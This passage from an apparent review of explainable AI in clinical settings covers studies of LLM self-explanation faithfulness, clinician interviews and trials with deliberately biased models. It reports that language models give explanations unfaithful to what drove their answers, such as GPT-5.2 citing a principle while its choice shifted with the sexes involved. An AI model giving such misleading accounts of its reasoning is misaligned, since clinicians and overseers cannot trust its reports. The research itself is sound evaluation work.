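This study covers much newer models than most of the others, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three of its seven datasets are medical (heart disease, diabetes and recurrence of breast cancer). Its patients come from real data. Editing one concept at a time can produce medically inconsistent patients, as happened when Mayne and colleagues applied the method of Matton and colleagues to breast cancer cases. All 18 models' explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. The result was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

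Any sensible remark about heart disease could help a predictor, so the researchers tested whether the explanations helped only by supplying general medical knowledge. They substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. It helped less, even when that model was more capable. The models' explanations therefore carry some information about their own behaviour that another model's explanations would not.

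*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that human participants also predicted a model's answers more accurately, and with more confidence, when given explanations. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the second question.

These gains leave most of the errors in place, since a predictor that improves by 37% still makes 63% of its original mistakes. In 6% to 9% of cases for the proprietary models, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it swerved into the men. At that rate, a clinician who reads forty explanations a night would see about three that are this misleading, with no way to tell them from the rest.

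Better models may not solve the problem. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with size among the small open models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change. This is easy to check by running the model on the edited text. Larger models did better, but prompting them with a rationale produced edits that were more like those people would choose and changed the decision less often. A developer who tunes prompts until clinicians like the explanations could likewise make them less faithful without noticing.

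### Where hidden influences remain

The favourable results of Mayne and colleagues are compatible with the poor results on hints because the two kinds of test put different things in the input. A heart disease profile consists of nine features, such as age, chest pain and cholesterol, all of which a model would naturally mention. A clinical explanation normally leaves out a hint or the heading "Crisis". Luo and colleagues applied the same measure of prediction to general-knowledge questions, choosing those on which a hint had changed the answer. For two 2026 models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, the explanations made predictions worse (gains of −8% and −19%). On the correlation score of Matton and colleagues, the models reached 0.27 and 0.34.

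Luo and colleagues then changed the answer to fit the explanation. Their program finds the concepts that the explanation doesn't cite as reasons, deletes them from the question so they can't influence the answer, and asks the model again without showing it the first attempt. This raised the correlation score to 0.87 and 0.92, while telling the model to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57. On the forum, the program would delete the heading "Crisis" because the model's reasons never mention it, and the model would then base its label on the post.

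This method would be risky as an automatic step in a hospital. If a model recommended penicillin for a throat infection without mentioning the patient's allergy, it would be asked again with the allergy removed from the question. The method was designed for hidden influences that should not count, such as prejudice, and it cannot distinguish them from contraindications. It also doesn't address unsound explanations, because cited concepts stay in the question whether or not they affected the answer. A hospital could instead run the shortened question as a check and, when the answers differ, show the clinician both answers and the removed text.

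## What clinicians say they want from explanations

An explanation that correctly reports what influenced a model's decision is still useless if the clinician misreads it, has no time for it or needed something else. Researchers study this by interviewing clinicians, asking them to rate explanations and observing them at work. In the forum case, an interview might reveal that the clinician wants to see the sentence supporting each C-SSRS item. Her ratings might show that she finds a list of items clearer than shaded words, and observation might show that she doesn't open either on a busy night.

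None of these methods shows whether an explanation improves clinicians' decisions. To find that out, researchers have to give clinicians some wrong labels and record which ones they reject. Clinicians' opinions of an explanation also don't show whether it is faithful to the model.

There is little data even on clinicians' opinions of explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 cardiac studies that used explainable AI. Almost half did not evaluate their explanations at all, and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals.

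### An early list of needs

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care staff to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency staff to imagine a model that ranked an apparently well patient as high risk. They then asked how the clinicians would check the prediction and what they would want to know about the system.

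The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know

- which variables drove the prediction for this patient, so that they could compare them with their own judgement;
- what the model had not taken into account, such as part of the patient's history;
- how certain the model was, perhaps with a threshold below which it would stay silent;
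- which changes over time had influenced the prediction;
- what they could do next.

The Toronto clinicians were less interested in seeing similar earlier patients, although Imrie and colleagues list this among clinicians' questions. They thought it could help with a diagnosis but not in an emergency, and they pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes.

Some of these requests protect patients better than others. A plausible but false reason can justify a decision to a colleague as well as a true one, but knowing that the model was not given the patient's history gives the clinician a specific reason to doubt it. The clinicians said they would accept a model with known weaknesses if they understood why it performed badly. All ten already knew about machine-learning tools, so clinicians less familiar with them may have different needs.

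### CHiRPE: word scores regrouped by symptom

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, tested a display much like the invented table that grouped the forum post's word scores by C-SSRS item. Their system looks for young people at high risk of psychosis, using a structured interview that covers 15 symptoms, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt. They had 943 transcripts from 581 people at 24 sites. The system works in five steps:

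1. A program recognizes the interviewer's standard questions and uses them to divide the transcript by symptom.
2. A language model, Mistral 7B, rewrites each segment as a summary in the third person.
3. A version of BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, classifies each summary as high-risk or healthy, and a majority vote decides the label for the whole interview.
4. SHAP scores the words in the summaries, and a program averages the scores for each symptom and draws them as a bar chart.
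5. Another language model, Qwen3-4B, writes a short narrative about an influential symptom and adds a quotation from the interview.

Dividing the transcripts by symptom raised the accuracy of the basic BERT model from 84% to 92%. A program that called everyone high-risk would also have scored 84%, because 84% of the transcripts came from high-risk people. The effect on healthy people is more informative. Using segments and summaries raised the share of healthy people that one version recognized from 40% to 81%, while the share of high-risk people it caught fell from 96% to 93%.

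Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants then rated seven ways of explaining a prediction, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted words in the text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Influential sentences from the summaries | 4.25 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |
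| Several narratives | 4.21 |

The last four formats all scored significantly higher than the two word displays but did not differ significantly from one another. Adding a chart to the narrative had no clear benefit, and selected sentences did about as well as a paragraph that another model had to write. The sentences are safer because producing them involves one fewer step where a model can introduce errors. However, they come from Mistral's summary rather than the patient's own words.

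These ratings measure how understandable the explanations seemed, not how faithful they were. Faithfulness is a particular problem for the narratives because Qwen wrote them from excerpts of the interview material and was not given the SHAP scores. SHAP determined which symptoms Qwen wrote about, but the narratives describe the person's symptoms, not how the classifier used them. An automated check also found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source.

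The symptom chart can also mislead, because its bars vary in length but every segment counts equally toward the label. Suppose eight segments narrowly count as high-risk and seven clearly count as healthy. The person gets the label "high-risk", while the chart shows seven long bars for "healthy" and eight short ones for "high-risk".

The questionnaire described the system as more than 90% accurate and called this "very exciting". That may have raised all the ratings, but it doesn't explain the wide gap between the ratings for word displays and text. The experts who rated explanations for Roy and colleagues also preferred scale items to highlighted words. Five of the raters in the CHiRPE study also scored how well each format matched their own way of understanding symptoms. The word chart received 2.0 out of 7, and the symptom chart with a narrative received 6.0.

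In written comments, some experts asked for more than a clearer display. One wanted a table of every symptom with its tenacity, distress, interference and frequency, which would resemble a completed rating scale. Another could not tell whether the system had read the full transcript or only a summary, which a clinician needs to know to judge what the model might have missed.

### Four prototypes and their readers

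The CHiRPE raters judged explanation formats without making decisions about a patient. In four other studies, clinicians talked through patient cases with a prototype. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed critical care staff in Australia (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*), and Haas and colleagues interviewed heart specialists in Germany. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) worked with an HIV clinic in South Carolina (*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*). Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) studied an online therapy service in Denmark (*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*).

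| Setting | Participants | What the model predicts | Explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical care | 7 doctors and 7 nurses | Deterioration, up to 8 hours ahead | Three main factors, from each of two methods |
| Cardiology | 12 cardiologists, 2 heart failure nurses, 1 internist | Sudden worsening of heart failure | SHAP chart, table of "what-if" cases, if-then rule |
| HIV care | 16 staff, including 4 physicians, 3 pharmacists and 2 social workers | Loss of control over the virus | LIME chart |
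| Mental health | 5 of the clinic's 9 screening psychologists | Which of four treatments fits | Questionnaire scores for and against, with a plot of uncertainty |

The four models use measurements, coded records or questionnaire answers, which clinicians already work with, and none uses free text. The studies therefore show how clinicians respond to familiar concepts, but not whether a language model can extract those concepts correctly.

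In the cardiology study, 12 of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first. It showed how much each of seven laboratory values had raised or lowered the predicted risk, and participants could understand it quickly. Ten said it matched their own judgement. The if-then rule used only two laboratory values, and ten participants complained that it was too simple or added nothing new. The participants evidently wanted an explanation that matched what they knew and also added to it.

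The "what-if" table explained the prediction with counterfactuals, listing three sets of laboratory values that would have changed it. Six participants at first misread these as successive measurements of one patient. Others saw a risk to patients. A change that lowers the model's risk score does not necessarily make the patient safer. For example, a higher haemoglobin level lowered the predicted risk in the table, and one cardiologist worried that this might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

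An HIV clinician similarly drew a conclusion about treatment from a prediction. The clinician imagined a display that attributed 15% of a patient's risk to homelessness, and would then have asked a social worker to look for housing. Housing may well help, but LIME cannot show that it would, because its weights describe only how the model's output changes with its inputs. Homelessness could raise the score merely because it is common among patients who miss treatment for other reasons. The staff had a better reason to seek housing, because they knew from experience that a patient without an address has nowhere to receive medication.

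It is reasonable for clinicians to want information they can act on. One clinician could already judge a patient's risk from the viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, and had little use for another risk score. The HIV staff first looked for the viral load and the count of CD4 immune cells, then asked about housing, insurance and family support. They also asked when each fact was recorded. Even a familiar concept such as "injection drug use" means something different if the entry is several years old.

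The HIV staff found the prototype easy to use (4.33 out of 5) but were less convinced by its medical recommendations and explanations (3.83). The researchers had told them the screens were static mock-ups with made-up risk levels, so these scores don't measure how much they would trust a working system.

The Danish prototype came closest to a concept bottleneck. It combines the answers on each questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9, into a score, then calculates the probability of each treatment from those scores and some background information. One of the four invented patients had a mild fear of bridges and low scores on every questionnaire. For this patient, the explanation drew attention to a relevant answer that several psychologists had overlooked, his "yes" to a question about phobias.

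All five psychologists wanted to see the patients' free text, which the model does not read. One considered it the most informative part of an application, because a patient with a clear depression score can also write something that rules out the treatment. The psychologists would let the model send clear cases to an interview, but only if someone had taken suicide risk into account, and one objected to letting it turn anyone away. The label "no concern" on the charity's forum has much the same effect as turning someone away.

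### When clinicians look for reasons

One HIV clinician would open an explanation only if the prediction differed from her own impression of the patient. Several cardiologists similarly wanted the SHAP chart shown by default, with the "what-if" table a click away for predictions that didn't convince them. Seven of the 14 critical care participants wanted short, optional explanations. They saw little need for one when the software suggests a bed, but more when two illnesses resemble each other. Two thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff.

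Explanations on demand save time, but they don't help when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. Suppose the charity's model labels a post "no concern" and the clinician skims it and agrees. She has no reason to open the explanation, which might have shown that the post does not mention past attempts. RAIR and RSR would not reveal the problem either, because both exclude cases where the clinician and the model initially agree. One solution is to show one line about missing information with every label and keep the rest of the explanation behind a click.

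These clinicians may also use explanations differently than they predicted. They had never used the software at work, and none of the four studies recorded how often they opened explanations on a normal shift.

### Two explanations for one alert

Most of the people Krishna and colleagues tested had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Rahman and colleagues showed such conflicts to critical care staff. For one patient, one explanation method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but none of the other method's three factors matched it. For another, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

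Most participants were not troubled by the conflict. They examine the patient after an alert whichever factors it lists, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. Six valued accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But three participants warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and a senior doctor expected to be less certain when given information out of context.

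This tolerance makes sense when clinicians respond to every alert in the same way, but it would be harder to defend if the explanation determined the treatment. If one method attributed a patient's decline to infection and another to bleeding, the doctor could not respond to both in the same way.

The researchers also showed staff only correct alerts, to find out whether they would dismiss a good prediction because of a poor explanation. In practice, nobody knows at the time whether an alert is correct, and a strange list of factors may be the only sign that it is false. The study therefore cannot show whether clinicians would notice that sign.

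The study also does not show which explanation was faithful. The researchers considered an explanation better if it matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm. But a model might predict a fall in blood pressure from a rising heart rate, and then "heart rate" would be the faithful explanation even though blood pressure set off the alarm. Participants had no better way to test faithfulness. One neonatal specialist preferred one of the methods because it "fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility.

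### What builds trust besides explanations

In all these interviews, clinicians said they would learn to trust a system mainly by using it. The Toronto clinicians wanted to see it succeed repeatedly with their own patients. Eleven of the 14 critical care staff mentioned repeated exposure or consistent performance, and five of the German participants described trust as a long process. One HIV clinician, who was "inherently distrustful" of AI, would consider adopting it after using it alongside normal practice for a while.

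Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians start using a system and less once they have got to know it. This is plausible, but the researchers interviewed each person only once, about a prototype, so they did not observe any such change.

Experience is also an unreliable guide when clinicians learn about only some of the errors. The forum clinician finds out that a label was wrong when she calls someone who turns out to be safe, but if she leaves a "no concern" post unanswered, she may never hear what happened to its author. After a year, she could trust the "no concern" label completely without having had a chance to find out when it was wrong.

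A model's agreement with the clinician's judgement can be just as misleading. One of the Danish psychologists came to trust the model more because the two agreed, while admitting that both might be wrong. Their agreement was not an independent check, because the model had learned from treatment choices made by psychologists at the same clinic and would tend to reproduce any mistaken habits they had.

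*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of patients, clinicians and the public. It sorted the influences on trust into three groups, which were understanding of AI, personal characteristics and experience, and practical usefulness, including how well a system fits into clinical work. In one Swedish study, primary care staff valued a skin cancer tool that dermatologists recommended. An Australian study found that explanations did not increase biochemistry staff's trust in decision support. Such results are hard to combine because only 15 of the 40 studies defined trust, and no two used the same definition.

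### How physicians judge diagnostic reasoning from language models

The prototypes above predict a risk or a treatment, but a language model can question a patient, propose a diagnosis and write out its reasoning. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (January 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues asked physicians to judge that whole process. Six language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, each worked through nine cases by questioning a simulated patient. For each case, a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field did the same. The researchers made the writing style uniform, and 37 other physicians ranked the nine analyses of each case they reviewed and scored them on seven qualities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ranked highest overall, just above the senior specialists.

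A statistical model then estimated how much each quality contributed to the rankings:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | 0.58 |
| Logic of the questioning | 0.44 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | 0.36 |
| Soundness of the reasoning | 0.33 |
| Completeness of the treatment | 0.26 |
| Completeness of the diagnosis | 0.23 |
| Appropriateness of the treatment | 0.18 |

The top result, which the researchers emphasize, is partly circular. They defined clinical acceptability as whether a response would be acceptable and usable in practice, including its coherence, feasibility and awareness of risk. This is almost an overall judgment of the response, so it naturally predicts the overall ranking.

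In preliminary interviews with 11 physicians, some said that getting the diagnosis right mattered most. In the rankings, which came from a different group, the logic of the questioning counted at least as much. The order is uncertain because the difference between the weights for diagnosis and questioning is small compared with their margins of error, and the two qualities overlap. Still, it would be unwise to rely on interviews alone to learn what physicians reward.

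Physicians' comments explain why the models' questioning mattered. One physician objected that a model had diagnosed tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. In a rare neurological case, Gemini found the right answer, which most other models missed, but could not support it with coherent evidence. Physicians also noticed textbook advice that did not suit the patient, such as large volumes of fluid for someone with heart failure and a kidney injury. Clinicians may therefore want an explanation to include the questions the model asked to rule out alternatives, as well as a list of findings.

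The physicians could see reference answers beside each analysis, which made a wrong diagnosis easier to recognize than it would be on a ward, where good questioning and fluent reasoning might make the same error harder to spot. They judged the quality of the written reasoning, not its faithfulness, and the study did not measure appropriate reliance.

### Explanations in daily use

Researchers have to observe systems in daily use to learn whether clinicians read explanations at work, and there is little evidence of this kind. Hospitals have for years used alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but studies of these alerts tend to measure other things.

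*Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes a system that paged emergency doctors about specific steps, such as taking blood cultures or giving antibiotics. It sent 371 pages in a 35-day pilot, and recipients called them helpful in 61 of 70 survey responses. A doctor has to know which patient a message concerns before an explanation can help, and one request was for the patient's name, because the pages showed only a record number.

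An older trial, *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, measured how long clinicians took to acknowledge an alert. The median was 169 minutes for alerts in the electronic record and 102 minutes for alerts by pager, a difference that could be due to chance. Some clinicians acknowledged the alert only after they had completed the recommended treatment. An explanation attached to the alert would have reached them too late to affect their decision.

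Inaccurate and repeated alerts also discourage clinicians from reading explanations. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that only 7.6% of a commercial model's alerts were correct in two American emergency departments. A doctor who opened every alert's explanation would read about twelve explanations of false alarms for each one about a real case. Half of the alerts for patients who did have sepsis came after it had begun. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where more than half of the main sepsis alerts were repeats. These figures help explain why clinicians in interviews put accuracy before explanations.

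None of these four studies reports whether staff opened an explanation, how long they spent on it or what they consulted instead, and none concerns a language model assistant. Some clinicians may not receive explanations at all. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

European law may be part of the reason for the gap. Haas and colleagues point out that testing a system in live care generally requires certification as a medical device, which in turn requires evidence of transparency that live testing would help to provide. Where a system is already in use, a hospital could have the software record when a clinician opens an explanation, which sentences she follows back to the notes and whether she then changes her decision. This would replace guesses about reading habits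 with data, although it would not show whether a clinician checked the evidence or just left the window open.

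## Experiments on explanations from diagnostic classifiers

To measure how an explanation affects clinicians' decisions, researchers give it to some clinicians, withhold it from others and compare what they decide. A usage log can record that a clinician opened an explanation and then changed her decision, but not what she would have decided without it. Many of these experiments have used classifiers that diagnose from X-rays or magnified pictures of moles, or models that recommend a dose, rather than language models.

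The findings about clinicians, such as whether they notice wrong advice when an explanation gives them reason to, probably apply to language models too. Findings about a particular display apply less well. Unlike a heat map on an X-ray, a language model can quote a sentence and name the C-SSRS item it satisfies, and it can also produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

### Why some of the advice has to be wrong

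Suppose the charity wants to know whether listing C-SSRS items helps its clinicians. It could show half of them the label alone and the other half the label with the items, choosing the halves at random so that they are alike on average. Some of the labels must be wrong, or there would be no errors for the clinicians to reject. The charity also has to analyse correct and incorrect labels separately, because the overall result depends on how many of each it included:

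overall effect = p × (effect when the label is right) + (1 − p) × (effect when the label is wrong)

Suppose the list of items raises clinicians' accuracy by 4 percentage points when the label is right and lowers it by 8 when the label is wrong. If half the labels are right, overall accuracy falls by 2 points. If 90% are right, it rises by 2.8 points, although the explanation and its effects for right and wrong labels are the same.

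An experiment that gives only correct advice can't test whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, so an explanation that persuaded them to accept everything would look ideal. Two studies have this limitation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians correct advice on eight chest X-rays, with or without marks showing where the problem was. The marks made physicians who were not specialists in the task more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also used only correct advice, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

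Researchers can also corrupt the explanation and leave the advice unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this for ten cases by shuffling the patient features and their contributions to the recommended dose, so that they no longer matched. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations resembled a rare but real clinical picture, and nobody told the doctors that the explanations were faulty. If doctors respond to shuffled explanations as they do to real ones, they are reacting to the presence of an explanation, not its content. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a non-clinical experiment in which explanations moved people closer to the AI's answer, and poor explanations moved them as far as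 good ones.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested explanations accompanying both good and bad advice in a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read nine vignettes, or written cases, of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

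Participants read the first two cases without help, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. The next six cases came with model predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used (226 people).

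The trial's public record, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over, another gave a high likelihood of heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third gave a high likelihood of COPD whenever the X-ray had been through a particular image filter. Each participant saw one of these biases, with standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

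These biases are shortcuts, like the charity model's reliance on the heading "Crisis", and the heat maps were meant to expose them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The table gives the change from baseline accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

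| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could be due to chance. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the maps did not fully protect clinicians, but it doesn't rule out that they recovered more than half the loss.

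The biased models mainly lowered clinicians' specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly judge not to have it. This was expected, because the models' bias could only add diagnoses. Heat maps did little to improve specificity.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the two columns reliable. The comparison with baseline is weaker, because everyone read the unaided cases first and may have improved with practice or grown tired. If the 11.3-point loss is an average over all three diagnoses, the loss on the affected diagnosis may have been much greater, since the model misled participants about only that one.

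### Whether the display, the training or the task was at fault

Jabbour and colleagues expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the explanations were designed to be obvious, with the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness.

But a clinician who notices that the colour lies over bone instead of lung must still work out that the model is responding to the patient's age, and conclude that its prediction of pneumonia is worthless for this patient. The map doesn't help with either step. Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar objection to heat maps two years before the trial appeared.

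The display is probably only part of the reason, though. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment with a tool for choosing antidepressants, a task that does not involve reading an image. Explanations again failed to protect clinicians from the tool's deliberately poor recommendations. In another study the paper cites, only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

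Training seems to matter too. In a radiology experiment that Nagendran and colleagues also cite, specialists rejected poor advice considerably more often than other doctors did, although it misled some specialists too. The Michigan participants treat respiratory failure, but other clinicians might have understood the maps better. A hospital doctor who sees colour over the ribs may not know whether a good model would ever use that area.

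The task may also have made the maps less useful. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed at least one lung lesion. Those who saw heat maps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's prediction, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sick patients judged correctly and the share of healthy patients judged correctly. Both groups correctly judged 90.4% of the sick patients, so the gain must have come from the healthy ones. The published averages imply that radiologists correctly judged roughly 68% of healthy patients without heat maps and 77% with them.

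For this task, a heat map points to the supposed lesion, and a radiologist can look there to see whether it exists. Respiratory failure is harder because its cause may not be visible at any one spot, and the clinician also has to consider the history and blood tests. If she already suspects pneumonia for other reasons, an odd heat map may not change her mind. However, the two experiments also differed in who took part, so they can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of expertise.

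A follow-up study could separate these causes by replacing some heat maps with a sentence such as "This prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" and training half the participants to recognize shortcuts. If untrained participants rejected the biased predictions after reading the sentence, the heat maps were probably the main problem. For the forum, the equivalent sentence would be "This label depends mainly on the board's heading".

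### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Dermatologists tell melanomas from harmless moles partly by named features, such as black dots at the edge or thick branched lines. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that looks for these features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. This is a concept bottleneck with a fixed rule, much like the C-SSRS method of Roy and colleagues. The model learned from 3,611 images annotated by 14 dermatologists. The display names each feature and outlines the region where the model detected it.

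The design cost no measurable accuracy. On test images, the model had a balanced accuracy of 81%, and an ordinary classifier had 80%.

In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases, always in the same order. They first worked alone, then saw the model's diagnoses, and finally saw the diagnoses with explanations. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% when they worked alone. The table compares the two phases with AI.

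| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all images | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnoses helped, but the explanations added less than a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%. They also agreed with the AI more often overall. The change in their agreement with wrong diagnoses has an interval from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so over-reliance may have increased or stayed the same. Appropriate reliance requires this agreement to fall, but a substantial fall is unlikely.

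One reason may be that the features are hard to verify. The researchers compared the features that different clinicians had picked for the same image, using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × (features both picked) ÷ (features picked by one + features picked by the other)

If two clinicians each pick three features and share one, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The average overlap was 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the model. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, since the model resembled the clinicians about as much as they resembled one another. But clinicians often gave different reasons for the same image. A clinician who is unsure whether a mole has "black dots in the periphery" cannot use that claim to detect a model error. Picking features from a list is harder than confirming a named one, so clinicians might agree more when checking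 the model's claims.

Concepts in text may be easier to check because a clinician can usually tell whether a sentence mentions a wish to be dead. The experts who reviewed posts for Roy and colleagues agreed closely, though on a different measure.

In the last phase, clinicians also saw how certain the model was. The intensive care staff interviewed in Toronto had asked for this information, but in the melanoma study it made no difference to trust, which averaged 6.95 when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was not.

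### A follow-up with better accuracy

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. This time balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnoses alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an additional correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

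The researchers suggest several reasons for the better result. Participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image, the classifier was more accurate, and the display showed only the feature the model was most confident about. The 2024 display had shown every predicted feature, including doubtful ones. The better result supports the requests in interviews for short explanations, but the study changed all of these factors at once.

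Some of the gain may come from a second look, because the dermatologists diagnosed every image first without explanations and then again with them. The researchers consider this unlikely because studies in radiology found that doctors remember few medical images. But a second look can help even someone who doesn't remember the first. Giving half the participants the explanations first would have shown whether the second look contributed to the gain.

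The dermatologists may also have improved simply by agreeing with the AI more often. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with it 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its main test set, higher than the dermatologists', so agreeing with it more often would usually improve their accuracy. The eye-tracking data give no evidence that explanations prompted closer scrutiny when it was needed. Dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they had an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

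The follow-up also changed how the model reaches its diagnosis. The researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that it could train on images without annotated features. The diagnosis no longer has to follow from the features shown, much as ShifaMind's concept scores play no part in choosing its codes. There is therefore less reason to believe that the follow-up's explanations are faithful than that the earlier model's are, even though the follow-up's came with a significant gain in accuracy. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, better decisions do not prove that an explanation accurately describes the model.

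### Advice without an agreed right answer

A biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma, but nobody can say for certain how much fluid a patient with sepsis should have received. Nagendran and colleagues studied this kind of decision with 86 intensive care doctors. For each patient, the doctors chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. Every doctor worked under four conditions with different patients:

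- the patient's data alone;
- the data with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the data with doses suggested by a model called the AI Clinician;
- the same suggestions with an explanation.

The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. It therefore showed the doctor why the model had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should receive the recommended dose.

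Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by 90 ml an hour on average from those of doctors who saw only the data. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. For the vasopressor, the average difference was the same with and without an explanation. The suggestion influenced prescriptions, but the explanation had no visible further effect. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense.

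The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Those who found them useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who did not. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that clinicians' own reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations. Their finding directly challenges the interview and rating studies, but they tested only one very basic type of explanation.

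The experiment can't show whether the doctors relied on the AI appropriately, because it had no standard for a wrong dose. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), three doctors avoided this problem by designing six sepsis cases with recommendations they considered safe or unsafe. They then piloted the cases on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of these ratings. Researchers can therefore plant clear errors even where the best dose is a matter of opinion.

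*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) also used six simulated patients with safe and unsafe advice. Physicians prescribed before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, as calculating RAIR and RSR requires. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Physicians whose first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital could not use unusual prescribing to predict who would be misled.

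### Whether clinical concepts beat attribution

The following table lists how much clinicians' accuracy changed when they saw an explanation in addition to the AI's answer. It includes an experiment described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with the predictions and a heat map.

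| Task | Participants | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) |
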